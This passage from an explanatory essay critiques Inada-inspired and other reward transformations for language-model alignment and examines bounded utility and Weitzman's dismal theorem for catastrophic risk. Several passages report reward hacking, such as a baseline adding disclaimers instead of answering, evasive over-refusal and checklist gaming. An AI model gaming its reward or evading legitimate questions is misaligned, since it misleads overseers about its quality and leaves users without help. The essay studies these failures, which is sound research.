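where u is power utility with curvature η. The threshold τ marks the lowest satisfactory score. Above it, each further point adds less than the one before, and a larger η makes the curve flatten sooner. Below it, each missing point costs β. The two pieces meet at zero because u(1) = 0 for every η. With η = 0 and β = 1 the transformation only subtracts τ from the score.

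In their main experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transform the harmlessness score, leave the helpfulness score alone and add the two. Their chosen values are η = 1, β = 2 and τ = 0, so a harmlessness score r becomes ln(r + 1) if it is positive and 2r if it is not. Three answers with the same plain sum then come apart:

| Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Plain sum | Sum after the transformation |
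|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.69 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 | −0.39 |

The first answer loses because its harmlessness deficit counts double. The third is very safe but not very useful, and it loses because most of its surplus harmlessness no longer counts.

The transformed score is concave, so it also penalises inconsistency. Suppose that one model's answers all score 0 on harmlessness, while another's score −3 or 3 with equal probability. Both models have a raw average of 0, but after the transformation the first averages 0 and the second averages −2.31.

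### The experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues built their language model and both reward models from Gemma 2B, a small Google language model that had been trained on example answers but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The data came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, in which people chose the better of two final replies to the same conversation.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried 24 combinations of values: η of 0 or 1, β of 1, 2 or 3, and τ of −10, −1, 0 or 5. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the answers of each resulting model with those of a baseline trained on the plain sum. They picked the combination with the highest average win rate on a validation set. The transformed model trained with that combination had a win rate of 0.75 on harmlessness and 0.52 on helpfulness, each measured on about 2,000 test prompts.

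These win rates leave out ties, and the judge declared a tie in 55 percent of the harmlessness comparisons. Over all comparisons, the judge found the transformed model more harmless in about 34 percent and the baseline in about 11 percent. If a tie counts as half a win, the transformed model's win rates are 0.61 for harmlessness and 0.52 for helpfulness.

The baseline was also easy to beat. When a user asked for hot dog toppings other than ketchup and mustard, it named none, wished the user a great day and added that it was not a doctor. The transformed model suggested onions, mushrooms and tomatoes. The baseline had learned phrases that raised its scores without improving its answers, which is known as *reward hacking*.

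The baseline also gave the two qualities equal weight, which weakens the comparison. When harmlessness scores fall below the threshold, the transformation with β = 2 works like a plain sum with double weight on harmlessness. The experiment did not include a baseline with tuned weights, which might have closed part of the gap.

### The curve and the kink

The transformation has two parts, the curve above the threshold and the steeper line below it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed each part in turn (an ablation).

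| Version (τ = 0) | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Average win rate | Average with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve and steeper penalty (η = 1, β = 2) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.635 | 0.565 |
| Steeper penalty only (η = 0, β = 2) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.58 |
| Curve only (η = 1, β = 1) | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.475 | 0.42 |

Without the curve, the model is somewhat less harmless and somewhat more helpful, and the average hardly changes. Helpfulness falls sharply when the steeper penalty is removed, because the model evades questions. Taken at face value, these results mean that the kink at the threshold produces most of the benefit, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues also treat β as more central.

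The preference for the curve depends on how one counts ties. If ties count as half a win, the version with two straight lines has the highest average of all 24 combinations on the test prompts. It also shares the highest average on the validation prompts with another version that has no curve. If Maura-Rivero and colleagues had selected by that measure, they would have chosen a function with no power utility.

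The collapse in the last row is hard to explain. With the curve alone, a point of harmlessness never adds more to the reward than it does in the plain sum, and above the threshold it adds less. This should make the model more helpful and less harmless, but the experiment produced the reverse. A heavier penalty should discourage harm more strongly, but with τ = 0 and no curve, raising β from 2 to 3 cut the harmlessness win rate from 0.65 to 0.25.

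Three of the 24 combinations, those with η = 0 and β = 1, suggest an explanation. In these, τ only adds the same constant to every score, so the ranking of answers does not change. These models should have matched the baseline, with win rates near 0.5. In the full results, which the workshop version repeats, they scored 0.66 on harmlessness and 0.51 on helpfulness at τ = −10, 0.47 and 0.67 at τ = −1, and 0.67 and 0.53 at τ = 5. Chance differences between training runs or side effects of the constant on the learning algorithm could produce such gaps. Either way, a win rate can move by 0.17 for reasons unrelated to the shape of the reward. The reported standard errors of about 0.01 are what sampling 2,000 prompts would produce, and they do not cover variation between runs.

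In a second set of runs, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the helpfulness score. With η = 0, β = 1 and τ = −3, the transformation again only adds a constant, yet the model's win rates on the test prompts were 0.75 on harmlessness and 0.52 on helpfulness, the same as in the main result, which used the chosen transformation. The experiment therefore cannot show that the transformation improves on a plain sum, let alone whether the curve or the kink is responsible. Testing either would take several training runs per setting.

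### Does it satisfy the Inada conditions?

The condition at infinity holds for any η above 0, because the transformation follows power utility above the threshold. The condition at zero does not hold. With β = 2, the slope never exceeds 2. The "+ 1" in the formula places the threshold at c = 1 on the power utility curve, so the transformation uses only the part of the curve to the right. A straight line replaces the part between 0 and 1, where the curve becomes infinitely steep. This replacement was practical, because ln c is undefined for negative c and reward models regularly produce negative scores.

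Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the conditions with someone who has no bread and gets a huge benefit from the first piece. They also write, mistakenly, that the conditions push low values towards minus infinity; √c satisfies the conditions but equals 0 at c = 0. The transformation and the conditions mainly share diminishing returns, which every concave function has.

The economic term *loss aversion* is a better name for a utility function that is steeper below a reference point than above it. The term originally described how people behave when they compare outcomes with what they expected or already had.

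The condition at zero doesn't serve its original purpose here either. In growth theory, theorists used it to avoid checking for corner solutions. A training algorithm adjusts the model step by step in whatever direction raises the score, and doesn't need a guarantee that the optimum contains some of everything.

### The missing zero

A second problem with the bread example is that "no bread" is a definite state, but no answer has "no harmlessness". The zero of a reward-model score is arbitrary and can differ between prompts.

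If every harmlessness score for a prompt rises by 4, a plain sum still ranks the answers the same way, because every total also rises by 4. With a curved or kinked transformation, the same shift can change the ranking. Suppose a harmful answer to some prompt scores −1 on harmlessness and a safe one scores 1. Adding 4 gives scores of 3 and 5, which fit the same human judgements equally well.

| Harmful answer | Safe answer | Gap before the transformation | Gap after the transformation |
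|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.41 |

If the harmful answer is one point more helpful, the first set of scores favours the safe answer and the second favours the harmful one. People's judgements are the same in both cases, and the scores differ only because of an arbitrary result of the fitting.

A fixed threshold therefore needs calibration, which means establishing for each prompt which score corresponds to a barely acceptable answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues instead chose one τ for all prompts by trying four values. With η = 1 and β = 2, raising τ from 0 to 5 cut the helpfulness win rate from 0.52 to 0.09, and they could not have predicted from the meaning of the scores that 5 was too strict. They acknowledge that better ways of choosing the threshold are needed.

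One remedy is to collect different data. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let raters reject all the answers on offer, an idea from economic models of consumer choice, where a shopper may leave without buying. The reward model gives rejection a score of 0. With answer scores R₁, R₂ and so on, the probability that a rater picks answer i is

P(i) = e^(Rᵢ) / (1 + e^(R₁) + e^(R₂) + …).

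The 1 in the denominator represents rejection, which has a score of 0, since e⁰ = 1. A score is now the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the answer to rejecting everything. Adding a constant to all the R values would change these odds, so the data determine the zero point. A positive score means the answer is acceptable for its prompt, and the standard can be stricter for a factual question than for a poem.

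Rho and Lee used their scores to choose among sampled answers. In a test on movie-review sentiment, a procedure that could decline to answer let through 70 percent fewer unacceptable answers than always taking the best of a batch. They did not train a model on a transformed reward, but the zero point of their scores is the kind of threshold that the Inada transformation needs.

Resampling the data can easily shift this zero. If raters reject every answer in 10 percent of cases and a developer resamples the data so that rejections make up half, Rho and Lee's formula implies that every score falls by ln 9, or about 2.2 points. Many acceptable answers then score below zero. Even without this shift, a score of zero means "just good enough", which is a sensible threshold but very different from zero consumption.

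### A transformation derived from an aim

An earlier proposal avoids the missing zero without new data. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, begin with a statement of what training should achieve and derive the shape of the reward from it. (Chirag Nagpal is an author of both papers.)

Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model, to preserve what it has already learned. If λ is the strength of this penalty and u the reward, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(u/λ) and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

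Wang and colleagues want a model that answers as the original model would if one kept only its good answers. This means multiplying each original probability by the probability that the answer is good. With λ = 1, the two rules agree if

u = ln P(good).

They then define a good answer as one that a rater would prefer to a chosen reference answer. If r is the score of the answer and r_ref the score of the reference, the logit choice formula gives P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)), and so

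u = −ln(1 + e^−(r − r_ref)).

This is the *log-sigmoid transformation*. For other values of λ, the target uses P(good) raised to the power 1/λ, and the formula for u stays the same. If the fitting procedure adds a constant to all the scores for a prompt, that constant appears in both r and r_ref and cancels.

The two transformations have a similar shape but flatten at very different rates. The table gives the value of one more point at various distances from the threshold or the reference score:

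| Distance from threshold or reference | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inada transformation (η = 1, β = 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Log-sigmoid transformation | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 | under 0.0001 |

The log-sigmoid's slope is also finite everywhere, so it doesn't satisfy the Inada condition at zero, but its justification never relied on that condition.

Wang and colleagues show the effect with two answers, one that raters would prefer to the reference 99 percent of the time and another they would prefer 99.9 percent of the time. Training on raw scores with λ = 1 multiplies the original model's ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by about ten. With the transformation, the factor is 1.01, which seems about right for two answers that hardly anyone could tell apart.

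When there are several qualities, the aim is an answer that is good on all of them. If judgements of the qualities are independent for a given prompt and answer, the probability of meeting that aim is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of the transformed scores. With two qualities, an answer that beats the references 90 percent of the time on each has a probability of 0.81. An answer that beats them 45 percent of the time on one quality and 99 percent on the other has a probability of about 0.45, although the raw scores of the two answers have almost exactly the same sum.

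The researchers used a canned refusal, such as "I can't answer that", as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the original model and used the 85th-percentile score. Training on transformed scores beat training on raw scores at every distance from the original model. When they combined helpfulness and harmlessness, they compared their method with the best of several weighted sums, which is a fairer test than comparing it with equal weights alone.

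Wang and colleagues' ablation is directly relevant to the Inada transformation. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed zero for all prompts gave worse results than the raw reward. Wang and colleagues call a constant reference "fundamentally not meaningful". Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe their own fixed threshold as more principled and scalable than Wang and colleagues' context-dependent one. The fixed threshold is simpler, but the ablation and the arbitrary zero point are both reasons to doubt that it is more principled.

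The log-sigmoid did less well in an independent test. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B on a single reward and compared the results with the starting model, so a 50 percent win rate means no change. The length-adjusted win rate was 0.1 percent with the raw reward, 47.6 percent with the log-sigmoid, and 70.8 percent with their own method, which uses P(good) instead of its logarithm.

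Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded, because extreme values destabilise training. P(good) lies between 0 and 1, but its logarithm has no lower limit. Their function is steepest at the reference score and flattens in both directions, so improving a terrible answer slightly adds almost no reward. The Inada condition at zero requires the opposite. Flattening may suit the learning algorithm, but it would be odd to believe that making a very harmful answer slightly less harmful has almost no value.

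### Can helpfulness still buy off harm?

Neither a kink nor a steep slope establishes a real floor, because enough helpfulness can still outweigh the larger penalty for harm. Under the Inada transformation as Maura-Rivero and colleagues used it, a harmlessness score of −3 takes 6 points off the answer's reward. The answer still beats the one that scores 1 on both counts if its helpfulness score is above 7.69.

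Transforming the helpfulness score as well makes this harder. With η = 1 and β = 2 for both qualities, the harmful answer would need a helpfulness score of about 1,613. With η = 2, no score would be enough, because the value of helpfulness could never exceed 1. The log-sigmoid has the same effect. With both references at zero, the harmful answer's total stays below −3.04, while the answer with two scores of 1 gets −0.63. A limit on the value of helpfulness therefore protects the floor. The Inada conditions do not guarantee one, since ln c satisfies both of them and grows without bound.

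OpenAI adopted a bounded reward for safety training in GPT-5, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). One model scores an answer's helpfulness h from 0 to 1, another scores its compliance with the safety policy s from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. An answer that severely violates the policy has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is.

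Multiplying h and s ranks answers the same way as adding ln h and ln s, and both logarithms are infinitely steep at zero. The product is therefore closer to the Inada condition at zero than the Inada-inspired transformation is. Its zero also has a definite meaning, because the policy specifies what counts as a severe violation. Training maximises the average of h × s, so an occasional zero lowers the average by a finite amount, whereas with logarithmic utility it would make the average minus infinity.

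The product does allow trade-offs in borderline cases. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.6 gets a reward of 0.54, slightly more than a fully compliant answer with h = 0.5. Yuan and colleagues report safer answers to questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses, less severe mistakes, and more helpful answers overall. But they compared their method with training the model to refuse, so the results do not show whether multiplying the two scores works better than adding them.

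Several methods from 2026 use a stricter gate. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by zero if an answer breaks any of a set of constraints against reward hacking. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), a near-zero score on a basic requirement such as factual consistency shrinks the whole reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies the idea to checklists by requiring related items to be satisfied together, because a model that earns a fixed amount for each item can satisfy the easy ones and skip the one that matters.

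A weighted sum can also enforce a minimum if its terms are bounded. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) scores safety as 0 or 1 and gives it the dominant weight. If that weight exceeds the most the other terms could add, an unsafe answer can never outscore a safe one. With unbounded reward-model scores, no finite weight could guarantee this.

Strict gates have a cost. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, trained three language models on lists of separately scored criteria and tested them on six benchmarks of general and scientific ability. The table gives the average scores, with the better of two weightings for the weighted sum and for Focal Reward:

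| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by hard rules | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Emphasis on the lowest-scoring criterion | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Weighted sum | 43.5 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward | 45.7 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

The veto probably performed weakly because it gives the same reward to a near miss and a complete failure, so the model learns little from either. But the benchmarks mostly measure quality, and a developer might reasonably accept losing a few points to prevent serious harm.

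Focal Reward itself applies diminishing returns. It estimates how fully the model's current answers meet each criterion and reduces the weight of criteria the model already meets. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to rewards with known upper and lower limits. If average format scores have reached 95 percent of their range and average correctness scores 40 percent, the simplest version of the rule multiplies the format weight by 0.05 and the correctness weight by 0.60. In mathematical reasoning, the approach improved correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons with a fixed-weight method, though each configuration was trained only once.

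These results support the complaint about the high end of the scale better than the Inada ablation does. Both methods rely on scores with a known maximum to detect when a quality is nearly satisfied. Neither creates a floor, and the second paper states that its rule does not force the model to preserve an objective it has already achieved.

### The value claim

The complaint at the low end rests on the defensible value claim that an answer harmful beyond some point should not win because it is also very helpful. Someone can hold this view without knowing anything about reward models, and many professional rules work the same way. For example, a doctor may not make up for a dangerous prescription by explaining it well. The claim implies that no amount of helpfulness should offset harm beyond that point, but the Inada transformation as tested only doubles the amount needed to offset it.

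Diminishing returns above the floor are also defensible, at least for harmlessness. Once a recipe is safe, more warnings add nothing and may make it worse. The argument is weaker for helpfulness, because the difference between a good answer and an excellent one can matter a lot to someone with a hard problem.

No comparable argument supports the logarithm, the factor of 2 or the threshold at zero. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose them because a judge model preferred the resulting answers, and they would have chosen differently if they had counted ties as half a win. The threshold is the hardest of the three to defend because it is supposed to mark the point where harm becomes unacceptable, but on a scale with an arbitrary zero it marks a different degree of harm for each prompt.

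## Infinite penalties near zero: power utility and catastrophic risk

An infinite slope at zero does little more than guarantee an interior solution when a planner knows the consequences of every choice. Under uncertainty, it can also make unlikely states with almost no consumption outweigh all the likely ones.

Let today's consumption be 1 and future consumption an uncertain amount c. Suppose the planner can give up a little today to add a sure amount to c. With power utility, the most the planner would give up per unit added, for a very small transfer, is

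γ·E[u′(c)] / u′(1) = γ·E[c^−η],

where E is the probability-weighted average. With η = 2, marginal utility at c = 0.0001 is 100 million times today's. If that outcome has a probability of one in a million, it adds 100 to the average. Ordinary outcomes, where consumption stays near today's level, add about 1.

The result depends on how fast probability falls as outcomes get worse. In the table, the probability falls either tenfold or a thousandfold each time consumption falls tenfold.

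| Future consumption | Marginal utility (η = 2) | Probability, slow fall | Added to average | Probability, fast fall | Added to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10^−3 | 0.1 | 10^−3 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 10^4 | 10^−4 | 1 | 10^−6 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 10^6 | 10^−5 | 10 | 10^−9 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 10^8 | 10^−6 | 100 | 10^−12 | 0.0001 |

If the probability falls quickly from row to row, the planner can ignore everything below the first few rows. If it falls slowly, each row adds more to the average than all the rows above it combined, so the average has no finite limit.

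### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that climate policy resembles the slow fall. His *dismal theorem* concerns distributions with a *fat tail*, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Such a tail is hard to detect in ordinary data. In his lecture slides *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman compared two distributions for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50 percent chance of more than 3°C and a 15 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. The fat-tailed distribution gives a 1.4 percent chance of more than 10°C, while the normal distribution gives a chance of 7 in 10 million.

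The theorem applies the idea to the logarithm of consumption. If ln c is normally distributed with mean 0 and a known standard deviation s, then

E[c^−η] = e^(η²s²/2).

This is finite, but with η = 2 it rises quickly with s, from 1.65 at s = 0.5 to about 7.4 at s = 1, 2,981 at s = 2 and 66 million at s = 3.

Suppose the planner must estimate s from n observations. Weitzman starts from a prior distribution in which the probability of a large s falls as a power, s^−k. After the planner updates on the data, that probability falls as s^−(n+k). More data make the power steeper, but e^(2s²) eventually outgrows any power of s, so its average over the possible values of s is infinite. The planner would therefore give up any amount of consumption today for one more guaranteed unit in the future. This holds for every η above 0 and every positive discount factor, so the usual disputes about how much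 to discount the future don't affect this result.

The infinity can come from consumption levels that no economy has and that people would die long before reaching. If n + k is 10 and η = 2, the probability density of ln c, multiplied by marginal utility, falls at first as outcomes get worse, then starts to rise when consumption drops below roughly 0.7 percent of today's. If n + k is 100, it starts to rise only near 2 × 10^−22 of today's consumption, which is about 10^−17 dollars a year for someone who now spends $50,000.

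Weitzman therefore adds a cut-off D, a level of consumption below which people die, and gives death a utility of 0. The cut-off follows from how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Let V be this value per unit of probability, in years of consumption, so that V = 100 means paying 1 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a one-in-ten-thousand risk. With η = 2, D = 1/(1 + V). Weitzman considers V = 100 a rough estimate for one person's life and thinks the value for civilisation is presumably much higher. He calculates that with V = 1,000, society would give up 83 percent of its consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The same formula gives very different answers for other values:

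| V | Cut-off D | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 98% |

Weitzman replies to critics who would remove the infinity by assumption. "It is easy to put arbitrary bounds on utility functions," he writes, but the answer then depends on the bound. He concedes that for any fixed cut-off, enough data would make the choice of cut-off unimportant, but he thinks climate science has too little data. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. That emphasis seems right, because the table supports his point without any infinity.

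### The St Petersburg game and bounded utility

The mathematician Gabriel Cramer described the *St Petersburg paradox* in 1728. A game pays 1 ducat with probability 1/2, 2 ducats with probability 1/4, 4 ducats with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds half a ducat to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite, yet Cramer observed that "no reasonable man would be willing to pay 20 ducats" to play.

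Concave utility solves Cramer's version. With logarithmic utility, and ignoring the player's other wealth, the game is worth 2 ducats. But in 1934 Karl Menger showed that a similar game exists for every unbounded utility function. In such a game, the prizes grow so fast that their utilities double each time.

A catastrophic-risk version of this game replaces unlikely large prizes with unlikely, very low levels of consumption. With η = 2, power utility is u(c) = 1 − 1/c. Suppose consumption is 1/(1 + 2^n) with probability 1/2^n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each possibility adds −1 to expected utility, so the total is minus infinity. One can dismiss Cramer's game because no casino could pay the larger prizes, but that objection doesn't apply here because consumption always stays between 0 and 1/3.

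*Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (Arrow and Priebsch, 2014) argues that infinite expected utilities contradict the axioms of expected utility theory. One axiom requires that if Z is better than Y, then Z with a sufficiently small chance of something worse is still better than Y. If the worse thing has a utility of minus infinity, no chance is small enough. Arrow and Priebsch conclude that a theorist must either restrict the gambles or bound the utility function, and they propose tractable utility functions that are bounded above and below.

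Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, took the first route, giving axioms that keep expected utility finite for every permitted gamble without requiring bounded utility. This is logically sound, but a planner cannot choose which gambles it faces, so excluding fat tails requires evidence that they don't occur.

Arrow showed in 1974 that if utility is increasing, concave and bounded below, expected utility is finite for every gamble with a finite expected payoff. The slope at zero can still be infinite, as it is for √c. The function ln c does not meet these conditions because it falls without bound as c approaches zero.

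Mathematical convenience delayed the acceptance of bounded utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage thought it reasonable but warned that it "would entail a certain mathematical awkwardness in many practical contexts". Arrow and Priebsch point out that Savage's own axioms already implied bounded utility, though he seems not to have realised this until a later edition of his book.

### Which assumption produces the infinity?

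In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the climate economist William Nordhaus traces strong versions of the result to two assumptions: a sufficiently fat tail and a utility function that falls without limit, or becomes infinitely steep, as consumption approaches zero. He considers the second unrealistic. With η above 1, it implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would leave nobody anything to consume, even if the probability of impact is 10^−1,000,000. Real societies, however, tolerate small risks when removing them is ruinously expensive.

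Nordhaus also distinguishes problems by how much the tail matters. In some, such as those with quadratic loss, the tail does not affect the best decision. In others, the best decision does not converge as one includes rarer events. Economists adopted both quadratic loss and power utility partly because they simplify the algebra, but under power utility the tail can determine the decision entirely.

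A small change in the probability distribution can determine whether the result holds. As Nordhaus reports, John Geweke found in 2001 that with power utility, expected utility is finite if log consumption is normal with known mean and variance, but can become infinite if people must learn these from data. In *Economics meets statistics*, Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013) therefore call expected power utility fragile, and attribute the dismal theorem to combining a utility function with an incompatible distribution. They prove that, under standard assumptions about risk aversion, willingness to pay for a guaranteed unit of future consumption is finite for every distribution only if marginal utility at zero is finite, as it is for exponential utility.

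Weitzman's theorem, however, requires more than an infinite slope at zero. Relative risk aversion must stay above some positive number all the way to zero, which power utility assumes by construction. Arrow and Priebsch mention a function that doesn't meet this requirement. It equals c(1 − ln c) for small c, and its slope, −ln c, is infinite at zero but only 9.2 at c = 0.0001. A one-in-a-million chance of that outcome adds less than 0.00001 to expected marginal utility, compared with 100 under power utility. A modeler who wants the Inada condition for interior solutions can therefore have it without adopting Weitzman's stronger assumption.

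Nordhaus tested whether real tails are fat enough to make expected marginal utility infinite, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15 percent, the probability that output drops below a share c of its peak shrinks roughly as c^4.2. For falls of more than 70 percent, it shrinks roughly as c^2.4, with a standard error of 0.75 on the exponent. He concludes that these tails are too thin, because with an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4. But his formula treats the exponent for cumulative probability as the exponent for probability density. Expected marginal utility is infinite when η is at least as large as the exponent he estimated. For the worst collapses, that threshold is about 2.4, close to the common choice of η = 2, though the estimate rests on overlapping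 observations, and the most extreme are all from Liberia.

A further objection, made in 2009 by John Horowitz and Andreas Lange and separately by Larry Karp, is that the theorem concerns only the first tiny transfer. Suppose future consumption has a one-in-a-million chance of being zero and otherwise stays at 1. With η = 2 and no discounting, the planner's willingness to pay for the first tiny amount of sure consumption is infinite, but the best total transfer is only 0.6 percent of today's consumption. Even this small reserve raises the worst outcome well above zero.

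Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that nobody can send consumption to the future with certainty, and that cutting emissions only changes the probabilities of different outcomes. In one of his examples, consumption and the probability density of warming T both fall as T^−2 when T is large. The loss of utility then grows as T^(2(η−1)), and the expected loss is infinite if η is 1.5 or more. If no affordable policy makes the tail thinner, every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity and the planner cannot rank them.

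Millner is less sympathetic to the prior in Weitzman's proof and notes that a different principle for choosing it leads to an exponential distribution for s. This would remove the power-law tail, but the answer in the normal case above would still be infinite, because e^(2s²) grows faster than any exponential distribution decays. A firm upper limit on s would make the answer finite, but raising that limit from 2 to 3 would increase the largest possible value of e^(2s²) from 2,981 to 66 million.

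### A bound is a value judgement

Millner's preferred technical solution is to change the utility function. He argues that economists are attached to power utility because they habitually turn convenient tools into theories. Weitzman's paper is an example. He criticises climate economists for using a quadratic damage function out of familiarity, but he uses power utility in a form he calls "analytically convenient".

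The alternative adds a constant to consumption, so that marginal utility is proportional to (ν + c/η)^−η. When ν is positive, marginal utility at zero consumption is finite. In Millner's example, which uses η = 4 and a very fat tail, willingness to pay varies by a factor of about 10^8 as ν rises from 0.001 to 1, and changes little above that. He therefore suggests that values of ν above 1 may be a good choice.

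But ν also determines how much more an extra unit is worth to someone with nothing than to someone with today's consumption:

| ν (η = 4) | Marginal utility at zero, relative to today's |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 billion |
| 0.01 | 457,000 |
| 0.1 | 150 |
| 1 | 2.4 |

At ν = 1 the results are stable because the function makes destitution only mildly urgent. Few people would accept that a meal is worth just 2.4 times as much to a starving person as to a well-fed one. Stability is a poor reason to choose a particular ν, since choosing it that way again puts mathematical convenience ahead of judgments about value. Millner accepts that any particular ν needs an ethical justification.

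He also cites a result by Graciela Chichilnisky that, with bounded utility, changes to sufficiently improbable events do not reverse a strict preference between two policies. This helps only if one knows how improbable is sufficient, which depends on the bound. If a catastrophe lowers utility by at most 100 units, a one-in-a-million chance of it lowers expected utility by at most 0.0001 units and rarely matters. If it lowers utility by a billion units, the same chance lowers expected utility by 1,000.

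More fundamentally, Millner argues that a utility function of consumption per person is the wrong tool for outcomes in which people die. If a disaster kills half of humanity and leaves the survivors as well off as before, average utility doesn't change. He proposes valuing a population by multiplying its size by the amount by which its average utility exceeds a fixed critical level. If average utility is 10 and the critical level is 2, a population of 8 billion has a value of 64 billion. That value falls to 32 billion if half the population dies and to zero if everyone does. Extinction is then extremely bad, but the loss is finite without an arbitrary cut-off on consumption. The critical level is still a value judgement, but it is about which lives add value to the world, and people can debate that directly.

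### Rare disasters in an AI objective

An AI objective can produce the same problem if it applies power utility to a quantity with a true zero. For example, a system that manages a city's water might get a reward of 1 − 1/c, where c is the supply as a share of normal. If the system plans with an explicit model of droughts, its decisions may depend mainly on the probabilities of droughts far worse than any on record. It could restrict water every summer because of a guess about those probabilities. The reward from the Inada experiment, whose penalty has a constant slope of 2, avoids this because halving a tiny quantity never doubles the penalty.

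A system that learns from sampled experience has a different problem, because with such a reward it may ignore disasters almost all the time and occasionally overreact to one. Suppose supply falls to 0.0001 in one simulated year in a million. The reward for that year is −9,999, which lowers the expected reward by only 0.01. In a batch of 10,000 simulated years, there is a 99 percent chance that no such year occurs and the algorithm learns nothing about the risk. If one does occur, it lowers the batch average by 1, a hundred times its true contribution. Weitzman raised a similar concern about simulations of climate policy, since most samples miss the outcomes that dominate the average.

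*Expected Utility and Catastrophic Risk in a Stochastic Economy-Climate Model* (Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues, 2020) adds random shocks to Nordhaus's climate model and compares power utility with a function whose slope at zero is finite. With thin-tailed shocks, the two functions led to similar recommended policies when shocks stayed near their average, but to markedly different ones after bad shocks. Power utility is therefore a crucial assumption, in Solow's sense, mainly where data are scarce, and tests under ordinary conditions would not reveal this.

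### Logarithmic barriers

Engineers also use functions that become infinitely steep, but for another purpose. Suppose a system should maximise x while keeping x at or below 1. A *logarithmic barrier* replaces the limit with an extra term:

maximise x + w·ln(1 − x).

As x approaches 1, the extra term falls to minus infinity, so the system stays inside the limit. The best x is 1 − w, which is 0.9 when w = 0.1 and 0.999 when w = 0.001. The designer can make the distortion as small as they like by shrinking w, although a very sharp barrier is harder to optimise.

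In 2019 Yongshuai Liu, Jiaxin Ding and Xin Liu brought this method to reinforcement learning as *interior-point policy optimisation*. Their algorithm maximises reward while keeping an expected cost, such as the average number of collisions, below a limit. It does this by adding to the objective the logarithm of the gap between the limit and the expected cost, multiplied by a small weight.

The barrier has the same infinite slope as logarithmic utility, but it takes the logarithm after averaging rather than before. Logarithmic utility takes the logarithm of each outcome and then averages, so one outcome at zero makes the whole average minus infinity. The barrier averages the costs and then takes the logarithm of the gap between that average and the limit. A disaster with a cost of 10,000 and a probability of one in a million raises the expected cost by 0.01, which narrows the gap only slightly.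 The barrier's weight is also only a setting of the algorithm, and the value judgement lies in the limit. Shrinking the weight on a good in a utility function would change the values, because that weight represents how much the good matters.

A logarithmic barrier is undefined once the system breaks the limit, which often happens early in training. In 2024 Baohe Zhang and colleagues used a barrier that becomes a straight line near the limit, and tested it on control tasks including a four-legged robot. Engineers can replace the infinite slope this way because nobody regards it as a claim about what matters.

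### Limits and finite penalties

A designer who wants to prevent catastrophes can also set a hard limit on their probability or subtract a large finite penalty. Suppose plan A has an ordinary reward of 10 and a catastrophe probability of 10^−12, plan B has 12 and 10^−7, and plan C has 18 and 10^−5. The table shows their scores under different rules. For the barrier, the gap is a share of the limit and the weight is 1.

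| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe counts as minus infinity | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | none |
| Hard limit of 10^−6 | 10 | 12 | excluded | B |
| Logarithmic barrier at the same limit | 10.0 | 11.9 | excluded | B |
| Penalty of 100 thousand | 10.0 | 12.0 | 17 | C |
| Penalty of 1 million | 10.0 | 11.9 | 8 | B |
| Penalty of 100 million | 10.0 | 2 | −982 | A |

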